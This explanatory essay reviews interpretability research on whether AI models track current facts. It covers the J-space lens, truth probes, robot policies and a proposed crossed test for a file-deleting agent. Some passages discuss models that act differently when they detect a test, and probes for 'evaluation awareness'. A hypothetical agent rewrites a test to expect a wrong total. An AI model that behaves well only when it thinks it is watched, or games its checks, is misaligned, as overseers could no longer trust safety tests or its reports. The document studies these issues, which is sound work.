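Here V holds the directions for two tokens, c holds the amount of each in the activations, and σ swaps the two amounts. For example, activations with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap, and everything else stays the same. When the prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the answer matching the swapped-in token became the model's first choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

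Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Other directions might carry the same concepts equally well, so Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept without using the lens. They split each direction into a part that they could build from a few token directions and a remainder. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. They then swapped each part separately in two tasks. In one, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions.

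| What they swapped | New item among the top five when naming | New answer comes first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for about 6–7% of the variation in the concept's direction in the naming task and 10–15% in the other task, but it produced most of the direction's effect on the answer. When the remainder had an effect, it was largely because it put the concept back into the J-space at a later layer.

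### Active in one task, idle in another

An experiment with Spanish text shows why activity and use need separate tests. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question. When they asked Claude to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates across tasks, but it affected the answer only when Claude had to name the language or reason from it.

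Claude needs some information about the language to continue in Spanish, so it must have been using another encoding. In a second, clearer experiment, Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in roughly the right place although no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties made no difference to where the lines broke. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

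An engineer therefore can't tell whether the agent's next deletion depends on the backup just by checking whether "backup" appears in the lens. To find out, she has to alter the agent's internal state during the task she cares about.

The results also vary more than the best examples suggest. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a single swap would carry over to different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may poorly match how it represents them.

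Commentators differ over how much the study establishes. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a collection that Anthropic invited. In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also ask for evidence that contents enter the workspace abruptly, as they seem to in people.

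Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input vectors for two countries and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This is some evidence that the model settles on one reading of its input.

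Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system, since many separate mechanisms could produce the same results. They also note that the lens selects directions by their influence on later output, which might explain why those directions have unusually wide effects inside the model. Because the lens has one direction per token, it can also miss concepts that take several tokens to express.

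Nanda is convinced that the model has some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and he repeated part of the study on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The experiments across languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which he thinks could be due to his team's errors or the weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This leaves open the simpler explanation that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, so swapping one partly swaps the other. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and thinks it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

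Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that particular contents are active and that some of them control particular answers. It is much weaker evidence about whether those contents are true. With "French" in place of "Spanish", Claude answered from a state that was false of the passage it was reading. In the Polish example, if the capital moved, "Warsaw" could still be active and control the answer the next day.

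A concept can also be active in a model without the model believing anything about it. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The word "orange" rose to the top of the lens's list at several layers, although Claude had no reason to believe anything about oranges. The lens lists words, and the word "orange" by itself doesn't make a claim that could be believed.

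Some of the words the lens shows may be clues to the model's attitude to what it represents. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model were treating the scenario as invented. When the researchers removed the directions for these words from the activations, the model sometimes behaved badly where it had behaved well before. This is consistent with the model not having taken the scenario to be real. But Nanda points out that removing a direction also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding word, and what it writes affects what it does next. The lens also doesn't show which part of the prompt "fictional" applies to.

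### Probes for truth

Other researchers have looked more directly for a sign that a model takes a statement to be true. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* and count a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell among the prominent results. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false statements, and it could then classify new statements as true or false. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. A classifier that had learned only which words go together might fail this way. It could accept both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", because both contain the same familiar pair of names.

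Later results were more favourable. Marks and Tegmark reported that truth has a clear linear structure in sufficiently large models. Directions found with one set of statements also separated true from false statements in other sets, and altering the activations changed whether a model treated a statement as true or false. Bürger and colleagues then proposed that two directions are involved. One, t_g, separates true statements from false ones generally. The other, t_p, separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

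A simplified version shows how this could explain the earlier failure. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Measured from their average, the activations are

h = τt_g + τpt_p

For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_g + t_p), so a probe trained only on these will use the direction t_g + t_p. For negated statements, the difference is 2(t_g − t_p). The probe will therefore separate true negated statements from false ones by

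2(t_g + t_p) · (t_g − t_p) = 2(‖t_g‖² − ‖t_p‖²)

If the two directions are equally long, the result is zero and the probe performs at chance. If t_p is longer, the result is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_p terms cancel and the probe recovers t_g.

So the failure on negation didn't show that the models lacked a general encoding of truth. The training statements may not have been enough to separate it from something else. Friedman and Duede cite further work from 2025 by Bao and colleagues as evidence that researchers can overcome many of these problems.

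The same difficulty could also arise with other properties. Friedman and Duede suggest that a probe might be detecting what is reasonable, what is common knowledge or what most experts believe. Most statements that researchers can easily verify also appear as facts in textbooks, so a probe could score well by detecting any of these properties.

Statements that have some of these properties but not others would be more informative. The claim that humans use only 10% of their brains is widely repeated but false. Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories, but no such detective ever lived there. If a prompt mentions that someone in Gdańsk thinks Kraków is Poland's capital, a model could represent her belief accurately without sharing it. A probe for what the model itself takes to be true should give different readings for what is true, what is true only in a story, and what only someone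 else believes. There is little reason to expect this of a probe trained only on plain facts.

When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma scripted conversations, stories presented as stories had relatively little effect on their factual direction, which suggests that it doesn't simply follow whatever the text describes. But a direction trained to stay accurate on "opposite day" still reversed after a conversation about chakras, so no single test of this kind is enough. Friedman and Duede report that there is no consensus on whether transformers have beliefs.

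### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede summarise them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that a system's supposed beliefs should be true where we would expect them to be, and that their truth should help explain the system's success. If a model plans Polish train journeys well, a state that marks "Warsaw is in Poland" as false is a poor candidate for one of its beliefs.

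Coherence means that the states should be consistent with each other. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and 0.7 to "Warsaw is not the capital of Poland". These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.6. Either the model has no settled belief about the capital, or the probe is measuring something else.

Uniformity means that the same representation should work in different domains. A direction found using statements about cities should also separate true from false statements about chemistry. If every subject needed its own direction, "truth" would probably be the wrong name for what researchers had found.

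Use means that the state should guide the model's output, which is the difference between encoding a fact and relying on it. Friedman and Duede think Marks and Tegmark's results suggest accuracy and uniformity, but they report Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the recent evidence on use is unclear.

These standards are more demanding than a single probe score, because a pattern of word associations might meet one and fail another. None of them requires an ongoing connection to the world. A model's state for Poland's capital could meet all four before the move, and afterwards the one new error would barely change the model's overall accuracy.

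### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that these tests can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they use "acceptance" for treating something as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An engineer who is almost sure that a backup exists may still plan as though there were none when she is about to delete the company's accounts, but not when she is about to delete a folder of temporary files. Her belief is the same in both cases, but what she accepts when planning depends on what she could lose.

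An acceptance might meet all four standards, since it can be accurate, fit with other acceptances, occur in many domains and guide action. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell beliefs and acceptances apart by how they vary. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances also depend on practical stakes. Isolated sentences vary neither the evidence nor the stakes, so a probe trained on them can't use this difference.

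A researcher could run a better test by giving the file agent the same log in two prompts, one about temporary files and the other about the only copy of the accounts. The feature for "a backup exists" behaves more like acceptance if it weakens in the second prompt, and more like belief if it stays constant while the agent acts more cautiously. The researcher should then keep the files the same and vary the evidence, for example by changing the date in the log.

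This design still uses a probe, so the objection applies more to the usual choice of data than to reading activations. Friedman and Duede say that working out a suitable dataset would itself require research. They recommend combining internal methods with observations of behaviour across many realistic contexts, and the two prompts are a small version of that.

Even then, the result might be hard to interpret. On one theory they mention, a person's beliefs come in fragments, and different situations bring out different ones. Someone may know that her street has a new name and still give a taxi driver the old one. A feature that changes with context might therefore be part of a fragmented set of beliefs. The chakra conversation could also be interpreted this way, though Lampinen and colleagues favour role play. The reversal is at least a reason not to call the feature's reading a settled belief.

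### Holding a belief answerable to the world

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan requires more for belief than a steady, useful and mostly accurate state. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that nothing fully counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can revise it in response to evidence from the world. A model without tools can respond to a correction that a user types in, but it cannot check whether the correction is true.

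The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith proposes a stricter standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes reckoning, or skilled calculation with representations, from judgment. A thinker with judgment is committed to there being a world beyond its representations, and defers to that world when the two conflict. For example, a walker who finds no footbridge where the map shows one concludes that the map is wrong, an error the map itself has no way to detect.

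A thinker can meet either requirement without constant contact with the fact. The woman in Gdańsk hasn't heard about the move, but she still holds her belief answerable to the facts, because she would treat a radio bulletin about it as a reason to change her mind.

An obvious reply is that tool-using systems can check their claims. An agent can search for Poland's capital and replace "Kraków" with "Warsaw". It can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct its mistake. Shanahan considers a similar case, a model inside a system that regularly consults an outside source. He answers that the ability to check belongs to the larger system, and that the language model within it is still only predicting sequences. This doesn't count against present engagement, since the working sense applies to whole systems. But anyone who calls the agent's state a belief should be clear about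 whether the believer is the model or the agent.

Smith's requirement is harder to meet, because a system can revise its states without deferring to the world. Suppose an agent writes a program to add up invoices, and a test shows that the total is wrong. The agent could correct the program or rewrite the test to expect the wrong total. Either change removes the error message, but only the first makes the total agree with the invoices.

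## What evidence would show that a model is engaged with a fact now?

As long as the invoice agent's test agrees with the invoices, nobody can tell which of the two the agent is following. To find out, someone has to make them disagree. In the same way, we can only tell whether a model is following a fact or a report of it when the two differ.

The design below is a proposal for doing this. Most of its parts come from published experiments, but none of the experiments described here combines them all.

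### Changing the backup and the log separately

To test the agent that deletes old files, the engineer builds a copy of the company's system, filled with files nobody needs, and runs the agent on it many times. Before each run, she tosses one coin to decide whether to leave the backup on the server or erase it, and another to decide whether the log reads "backup complete" or "backup missing". She gives the agent the same instructions every time. In each run, she records the output of a probe for "a backup exists" and whether the agent deletes the files.

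The agent might be relying on a stored fact, for example because its training text usually describes company servers as having backups. It might be accepting the log, or it might be querying the backup server before each deletion. These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Backup on the server | Log entry | Stored fact | Accepted report | Live reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "complete" | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
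| Present | "missing" | Deletes | Stops | Deletes |
| Erased | "complete" | Deletes | Deletes | Stops |
| Erased | "missing" | Deletes | Stops | Stops |

If the feature guides the agent, the probe should output "exists" in the runs where the agent deletes and "missing" in the runs where it stops. In ordinary use the backup is present and the log is correct, so all three explanations lead to the same prediction. Even months of correct operation may therefore give no reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

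Real agents will probably give mixed results, so the engineer needs a measure. Let P(f, r) be the proportion of runs in which the agent deletes, where f is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if she has erased it, and r is 1 if the log reads "complete" and 0 if it reads "missing". Then

effect of the fact = ½ { [P(1,1) − P(0,1)] + [P(1,0) − P(0,0)] }

effect of the report = ½ { [P(1,1) − P(1,0)] + [P(0,1) − P(0,0)] }

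If the agent relies only on a live reading, the effect of the fact is 1 and the effect of the report is 0. If it relies only on the report, the effects are 0 and 1, and if it relies only on a stored fact, both are 0. Suppose she does 20 runs in each condition and, in the order of the table, the agent deletes the files in 20, 14, 5 and 1 of them. The effect of the fact is ½(0.75 + 0.65) = 0.70, and the effect of the report is ½(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.25. The agent mostly follows the server, but it still deleted files without a backup in 5 of the 20 runs with a false log entry, which may matter more to the company than the averages.

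She can calculate the same two effects for the probe's output. If the probe's output changes with the server while the deletions change with the log, the agent encodes the server's current state but doesn't act on it.

Crossing two factors in this way is a standard method that interpretability researchers have begun to use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed a prompt's purpose with its layout. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) varied the position of objects separately from the instruction given to a robot.

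The engineer wrote the log entries by hand, so she should also do some runs in which she erases the backup and lets the logging program run normally. If that program writes the log by checking the server, an agent that follows the log is also following the backup indirectly. An agent that stops in these runs is engaged with the backup through the log, even though a forged entry would fool it.

### Cutting the channel, timing the response and contradicting what is stored

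The engineer can next block the agent's connection to the backup server and keep changing the backup. If that connection is the only channel, the probe's output and the agent's behaviour should both stop following the backup. If they still follow it, the agent has some other source. When she restores the connection, both should catch up. She should also check whether the agent stops deleting when its queries fail, as a cautious agent would, or carries on with the last answer it received, in which case it is relying on a stored fact.

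The delay between a change and the agent's response shows how recent a fact the agent is engaged with. Suppose the agent queries the server every 15 minutes and deletes two files a minute. If the backup disappears at a random moment, the agent will take 7.5 minutes on average to find out and will delete 15 files in that time. In the worst case, it will delete 30. The engineer should make many changes at random times, because a single change might fall just before a query and make the agent look much quicker than it is.

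For the third check, she gives the agent a stored fact that conflicts with what it will observe. For example, the instructions could state that the backup runs every night and is always there, while the server returns an empty folder. An engaged agent should act on the empty folder. But an agent that accepts every new piece of text would also pass, so she should also try a forged log entry that contradicts the server while the server still lists the backup. The agent should then act on the server's list.

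Finally, she patches the feature. While the backup is present, she replaces the feature's value with one from a run in which the agent had found the backup missing. This should make the agent stop. In a harder test, she erases the backup, lets the agent query the server, and holds the feature at the value for "exists". If the agent now deletes the files, its response to losing the backup normally depends on that feature. If it stops anyway, information about the loss is affecting its behaviour by another route, such as the script that checks the server by itself.

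### Robots that reach for where things used to be

Robots provide the closest existing test, because researchers can move an object and see where the arm goes. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The camera can supply current information about where objects are, so the model is plausibly engaged with the position of whatever it is asked to pick up.

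Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six of these models in simulation. They swapped the requested object with another, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always went to where the object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

π0.5 did register the move internally. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the model's attention from the bottle's name to the bottle in the image rose from 0% to 30%. They then blocked each of two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. On one route, the parts of the model that process the image take in the instruction and pass on where the named object is. On the other, the parts that produce the movement read the instruction directly. For this test they used a stricter count, because in two of the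 five tasks the moved object stood where another task's object had been in training. By that count the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

The object's current position was therefore already partly guiding the arm, while the object's name steered it towards a remembered place. In the original scenes, where the two places coincide, the model with the direct route blocked still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs, so testing the robot on familiar arrangements could not have revealed the conflict.

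Zhang and colleagues used the same cuts to correct the model. If v is the movement it predicts, v_g is the contribution of the route through the image and v_d is the contribution of the direct route, the corrected movement is

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where a and b set the strength of each correction. On a larger set of tests with moved objects, this raised the rate of reaching the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the rate of completing the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Strengthening the live route made the arm follow the object more often, which is further evidence that the route carries its current position.

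π0.5 is engaged with the object's position, in the working sense, in a minority of runs. Its attention depends on the object's current position in the one example, but a remembered position usually determines its action. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the earlier study that introduced these rearranged scenes, describes a starker case in which researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

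A robot can also fail to act on its user's current request. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four models moved toward the originally requested object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs and toward the newly requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a physical robot, the models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 moved toward the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of runs. Yet linear probes recovered the newly requested object from the models' activations with high accuracy. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had already reported the same behaviour in nearly all of its runs, but did not use probes.

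*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5's activations stayed mostly the same even when the researchers gave it an empty instruction. Probing can still succeed in such a case, since a probe may need only a small difference in activations. The result also means that cutting off an input channel can leave most of a model's internal state and behaviour unchanged.

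A probe for an object's current position may be a poor guide to whether a robot would respond if the object moved. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compared robot models that had received different extra training. A probe could read an object's current position almost equally well in two variants, but the variants differed in how well it could read where the object would be 16 steps later. Across 12 trained models, how well a probe could read this future movement correlated at 0.82 with success after objects had shifted. Twelve models is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't show that the models used the information.

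### Finding out what a patch carried

The robot experiments in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* come closest to the patching step of the proposed test. They tested whether the part of the model that produces movement receives the layout of the scene, the identity of the requested object, or only the place to reach.

Suppose there is an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers patch in activations from a second run and see whether the arm changes direction. They chose the second run in three ways:

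| What the patched activations carry | Objects swapped, banana requested | Same layout, banana requested | Objects swapped, apple requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | Arm changes direction | No change | Arm changes direction |
| Requested object | Arm changes direction | Arm changes direction | No change |
| Place to reach | No change | Arm changes direction | Arm changes direction |

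In the first comparison, the second run's target is also on the left, so a patch that carries only a location has no effect, while one that carries "banana" sends the arm to the banana on the right.

A score of 1 meant that the patch had fully shifted the arm's path to the one it would have taken towards the other object. In all three models, patches between the language part and the movement part scored at most 0.022 in either direction when the target's place stayed the same. When the place changed, the effects were large and concentrated in a few layers. In one model, MolmoBot, patching three neighbouring layers moved the path almost 70% of the way. Further patches on selected tokens also supported the conclusion that the movement part receives a place to reach. Earlier in the network, the image tokens carried the layout and the noun carried the object's identity.

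This is good evidence that the arrangement of the scene affects a feature, which in turn affects the movement. But it covers only the first moment of each run, with 13 pairs of objects and two possible places. It doesn't show whether the arm would change course if someone moved the apple during the reach.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, followed an internal reading for the whole of a run. They trained a linear probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task was left, using only successful demonstrations. For a demonstration of length T, the label at time t was

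ζ = 1 − t/T

which falls from 1 to 0. A probe trained on these labels could in principle have learned to act as a clock, because in a successful run progress and elapsed time go together. But when the robot got stuck or made a mistake, the reading tended to fall behind the clock, so it must have depended on more than elapsed time. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the gap to predict failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on physical robots.

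In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a probe on the model's activations predicted progress well in unfamiliar runs (R² of 0.807), while a linear probe on the raw observations failed completely. The model had evidently put information already in the images into a form that is easier to read. But the robots in the failed runs did not recover, even though their activations contained signs that they were behind.

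### A map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for an agent that receives only text. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and its task was to navigate a grid. At each step, the prompt showed the walls, the goal and the agent's position, and the model chose to move up, down, left or right.

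A probe with a hidden layer correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It did best on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had written out its reasoning, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activations by then mostly concerned the next move.

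Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that the model was often choosing reasonable moves based on an imprecise map of the grid.

That is possible, but two things weaken the inference. First, in an open grid with the goal above and to the right, two of the four moves are right, so a wrong move will often look right on an inaccurate map by chance. Second, moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid between 61% and 87% of the time, depending on grid size, which also suggests errors in the probe. In those cases the model was apparently using information that the probe had missed.

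The patching results were inconclusive. The researchers took activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different square and swapped them in at one layer. The chosen move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Swapping all the layers at once always changed the move, but this was almost guaranteed. Replacing every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer copies the other run's answer.

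The true grid also always matched the description in the prompt, so the study can't show which of them the agent would follow if they differed. An informal test hid most of the grid until the agent had been near it, which came closer to testing real tracking. GPT-OSS-20B then revisited places it had already been and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. So did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, though newer models might do better.

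### An account that seems to lock itself

A fact that stays the same can be as good a test as one that changes. One experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, about 4,000 invented sessions on a website with a login page. Three failed logins lock an account permanently, and logging out resets the count. The sessions listed events such as failed logins but never the state of the account, so the model could only infer it from the events.

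A linear probe read the correct state from the activations 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for guesses based only on the words of the transcript. In the harder cases, the same events in a different order would have led to a different state. The probe got 80.8% of these right, while no method that ignores order could have got more than 60.4%. The model was therefore tracking the order of events to some extent, not just which events had occurred.

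But when only the number of failed logins could distinguish an account with two failures from a locked one, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. Immediately after a failed login, it correctly read "two failures" in 82% of cases. This fell to 34% after two to four further turns in which nothing relevant happened, and to 10% after five to eight such turns, mostly because the reading changed to "locked". Over the same period, accuracy on accounts that really were locked rose from 59% to 96%.

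Nothing had happened to the accounts in those turns, so anyone who looked only at the later sessions would have gotten an impressive but misleading result for "locked". A test of present engagement should therefore include long stretches of text in which the fact stays the same.

These results don't show that the model came to believe the accounts were locked. The researchers trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases where the original probe had confused "two failures" with "locked". The new probes agreed only 34% of the time, although the original probe's confidence had been high. If the activations had clearly encoded a wrong state, the two probes should usually have agreed on it. The filler must have altered something for the errors to shift in one direction, but the activations probably contained no definite count. The model also only read these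 sessions and never acted in them, so the experiment did not test whether it would use information about an account's state.

### How often agents act on what they observe

Papers on robots and simulated agents that use language models often describe feedback and self-correction. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on such systems to determine what the reported experiments establish. In 97 of the papers, researchers altered the language component, or its link to the rest of the system, and observed an effect on behaviour. Only 30 (28.6%) showed that an observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later attempt.

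Guo and colleagues separate three results that a paper might report as self-correction. Suppose an agent is deleting files and finds that the backup is missing. If it writes "do not delete" in its notes, that is a revision. If it then stops deleting, they call that closure, and if it goes on to restore the backup, that is recovery. An agent could write the note and delete the files anyway, so the note is not evidence of closure.

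Statler and DECKARD both keep an explicit record of their surroundings. Statler can update its record from the action it has attempted, without a separate observation that the action worked. If a robot using such a system dropped a cup on the way to a shelf, its record might place the cup on the shelf. DECKARD, by contrast, starts with a language model's predictions about what leads to what, but marks a prediction as verified only after the agent has reached the result itself.

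The 30 papers are evidence that what happened affected what an agent did next, which is an important part of present engagement, but they don't necessarily show that any particular feature carried the information. The 28.6% is not an estimate for the whole field, because Guo and colleagues selected papers in which they could trace the role of language. One author did most of the classifying, and a system may respond to outcomes even if its designers never reported testing whether it does.

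### Features for being tested

One external fact that especially interests developers is whether someone is testing the model. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, safety tests would be misleading. Several groups have therefore trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary ones and treated the results as a measure of "evaluation awareness".

Test prompts usually look like tests. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, to distinguish standard benchmark questions from users' chat messages. Another language model then rewrote chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding mainly to layout.

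A new probe that Devbunova trained on all four kinds of prompt misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational tests. But the rewritten messages all came from one language model and the conversational tests from one collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise those two sources rather than a feature for being tested. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although those prompts are meant for testing models.

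*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tries to remove differences in layout by building a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. This excludes many accidental cues, but the remaining wording is itself a cue, so the probe's direction shows how the model responds to being told, more or less openly, that it is in a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds that the choice of wording matters a great deal, since the ranking of models by how aware they seem changes with the prompts used. The paper presents this only as a claim about measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

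The crossed design would separate whether someone is testing the model from whether the prompt looks like a test. If a user and a tester sent the same message, the activations would be the same, as in the independence argument. On a first message, a feature can track whether the model is being tested only through traces that testers leave in their prompts. An agent with tools might do better by looking for evidence, for instance by sending an email and waiting for a reply. If its "test" feature changed depending on whether a reply came, while the wording of the task stayed the same, the feature would be tracking more than the look of the prompt.

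### "A thermostat would pass"

A working thermostat would do well on most of the proposed test. Its sensor tracks the room temperature and isn't affected by a false number on a notice by the door. Disconnecting the sensor stops the response, and forcing the reading up switches off the boiler. The check that uses a new observation to contradict a stored belief doesn't apply, because the thermostat has no stored belief about the room.

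The working sense of engagement was meant to include thermostats, so the test isn't too easy just because a thermostat can pass it. Someone who objects that it is too easy is asking for more than engagement in this sense, such as understanding, belief or a readiness to correct one's representations against the world. A system could pass every part of the test without any of these.

An engineer can still look in behaviour for evidence of more than a thermostat's kind of engagement. When the backup disappears, the file agent might also postpone a software update, warn the administrator and answer a question about the backup correctly. If patching one feature changed all of these behaviours, the agent would be using the fact much more flexibly than a thermostat uses the temperature. That would weaken the comparison with a thermostat, though it would not prove that the agent had beliefs.

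### "Text and tools are too indirect"

A person who sees an empty shelf has a closer relation to it than an agent that reads an inventory file. Anyone who uses "engaged" to mean that a system perceives the thing itself will not accept a search tool, a log or a helpful user as a substitute. This standard is stricter than the working sense, and most people who manage backups would not meet it either, because they know about the backups only from a screen.

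Indirectness can still defeat a particular claim of engagement, because every link is a place where the dependence can weaken or break. Suppose a fact has two possible values and passes through n links, each of which reports it correctly with probability p. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the last report matches the fact with probability

½ [1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ]

If each link is right 95% of the time, the result is right about 86% of the time after three links and about 67% after ten. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Delays at each link also add up.

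The engineer should therefore remove the backup itself and leave the rest of the chain working as usual. If she only edits the log, she tests the agent's dependence on the log. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that agreement with a simulator shows that a system fits the simulator's model of the world, while a direct sensor reading can show that the system fits the surroundings the sensor measured.

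Testimony works the same way. A model whose user types in the news each morning can be engaged with the news for as long as she keeps doing so and reports it accurately. After she stops, her last message is a stored report, even if it looks recent in the prompt.

### "It could be a perfect recording"

In the proposed test, the engineer sets the fact herself by tossing a coin, whereas the investigator couldn't control whether the tank was full. A recording made before the tosses has a one in 2ⁿ chance of matching all n of them, or about one in a million for 20 tosses.

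A source that keeps matching the tosses is almost certainly receiving information about them, but that information might not be about the backup. Suppose the agent can read a list of recent commands on the server, including the engineer's command to erase the backup. The agent could stop whenever it finds that command, without ever checking the backup itself. The engineer can test for this by sometimes issuing the command with a mistake, so that it appears in the list but erases nothing, and by sometimes unplugging the backup disk without issuing any command. An agent that tracks the backup will continue after the failed command and stop after the disk is unplugged.

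No finite series of trials can rule out a source that passes all of them and fails the next one. The same is true of tests of a thermostat, a fire alarm or a person's eyesight. Trials therefore can't give certainty, but the working sense never required it. The replay that researchers have found in robots was much easier to expose than this hypothetical source, since moving or removing a single object was enough.

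The engineer still learns only about the conditions she tried. An agent that reliably notices when a backup disappears may not notice when a backup is present but corrupted, because its query returns only a list of file names. It would then be engaged with whether the backup file exists, but not with whether anyone could restore the company's data from it. She also has to repeat the test after any change to the agent, its tools or the server, since the change could cut off the agent's access to the fact.
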